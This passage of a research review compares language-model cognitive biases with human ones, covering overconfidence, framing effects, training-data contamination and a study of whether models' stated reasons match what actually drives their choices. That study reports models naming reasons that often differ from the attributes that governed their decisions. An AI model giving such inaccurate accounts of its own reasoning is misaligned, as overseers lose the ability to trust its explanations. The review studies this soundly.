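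*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of newer models. It argues that most human-like biases have persisted in them, often in exaggerated form, and that training may hide social biases without removing them. The two papers cover different biases, so both could be right. Some model errors don't resemble human ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong answer, or reasoned wrongly and gave the right one.

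### The reasons a model states

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices with what predicted those choices. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models chose one option from each pair, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each model then said which attribute had mattered most.

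For each model and subject, the researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each attribute carried:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's advantage in levels on one attribute, and each β is that attribute's weight. Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for durability, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, two levels worse on safety, and equal on adherence. The sum is 1.5 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.7, so the model should choose A 67% of the time, mainly because of efficacy.

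On new problems, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices, and the attribute that the model named matched the formula's main attribute 61.0% of the time. The second figure understates the agreement, because the researchers took the main attribute from the option that the formula predicted. When that prediction was wrong, the main attribute favoured the option that the model had rejected, so the model was unlikely to name it when explaining its choice. If the attributes never matched in those cases, they matched in about 76% of the correctly predicted choices (61.0 / 80.4).

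When a model's stated reason differed from the inferred one, the stated reason often had some influence on the choice, but usually less than the inferred one. The researchers examined 314 such cases and removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute that the formula had identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the one that the model had named.

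A model's explanation of why it kept an answer is therefore limited evidence about the cause, and the same is true of people's explanations. Students in Henkel and Mather's study gave reasons for choices they had never made.

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning stable tendencies in how they choose. They draw on superficialism, the philosophical view that having a belief means behaving in certain stable ways, whatever the inner workings. A superficialist could accept that a model believes its answer because it shows the same pattern as people and responds to changes in the same way, and treat whether it performs the same computation as a separate question. But the evidence supports only a weak version of their conclusion, because the models' choices varied with the order of the options and from one run to the next, and the problems were artificial.

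### Weaknesses shared by most of these studies

Small changes in a prompt can have larger effects than the differences researchers are trying to explain. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting problem, 20 times each. The models chose a particular option in 4.3% of responses to one description and 68.8% of responses to the other. People also react to wording, so this sensitivity alone does not distinguish models from people. But a thousand runs of one prompt give a precise result for that prompt, which may be a poor guide to results for other prompts. Researchers can sample wordings, as they sample participants, and report how much the effect varies.

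The models' training data probably includes many classic experiments and discussions of their results. A model may recognise a famous question and give the textbook answer, which makes it look more rational than it is, or repeat what participants did, which makes it look more human. New questions, as in the tests with invented cities and with questions built from database facts, reduce this problem, but a model may still recognise the type of question.

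The human data are often a poor match for the model data. Bini and colleagues compared models with the majority choices in earlier publications, some almost fifty years old. Other studies used paid online volunteers, students or expert quiz players. Some paid people for reporting their confidence honestly but gave the models only an instruction. Repeated runs of one model also vary less than different people do, which inflates effects measured in standard deviations.

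Language models change faster than researchers can publish studies of them. Bini and colleagues began in 2023, and newer models had replaced the ones they tested by the time their paper appeared in January 2026. Their comparison covers two generations of models, too few to predict how human-like the models of late 2026 will be.

### Where each effect stands

The table rates the evidence for each of the four claims. "Open" means that no experiment has tested the claim well enough to decide.

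| Effect | Same pattern | Same response to changes | Same computation | Same motive or experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on average | Yes for most models tested, though its size varies widely | Mixed. Considering alternatives seems to help some models | Open. Training may be a separate cause in models | No evidence |
| Hard-easy effect | Largely. GPT-4o lacked people's underconfidence on easy tasks | Partly. Models' confidence changed less with difficulty, but on different questions | Possible, but a mindless forecaster could share it | Not needed to explain the effect in either |
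| More confidence in a visible earlier answer | Yes in Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. o1-preview also kept visible answers more often | Partly. A false label is enough in both | Open. A tendency to repeat text fits too | No evidence |
| Too much weight on opposing advice | No. People usually give advice too little weight | Open. No study gave both the same advice | No evidence | No evidence |
| Attitudes that follow an essay just written | Yes in GPT-4o | Partly. Choice increased the shift, but most of it occurred without choice | Disputed. A supplied essay also shifts ratings | No evidence |
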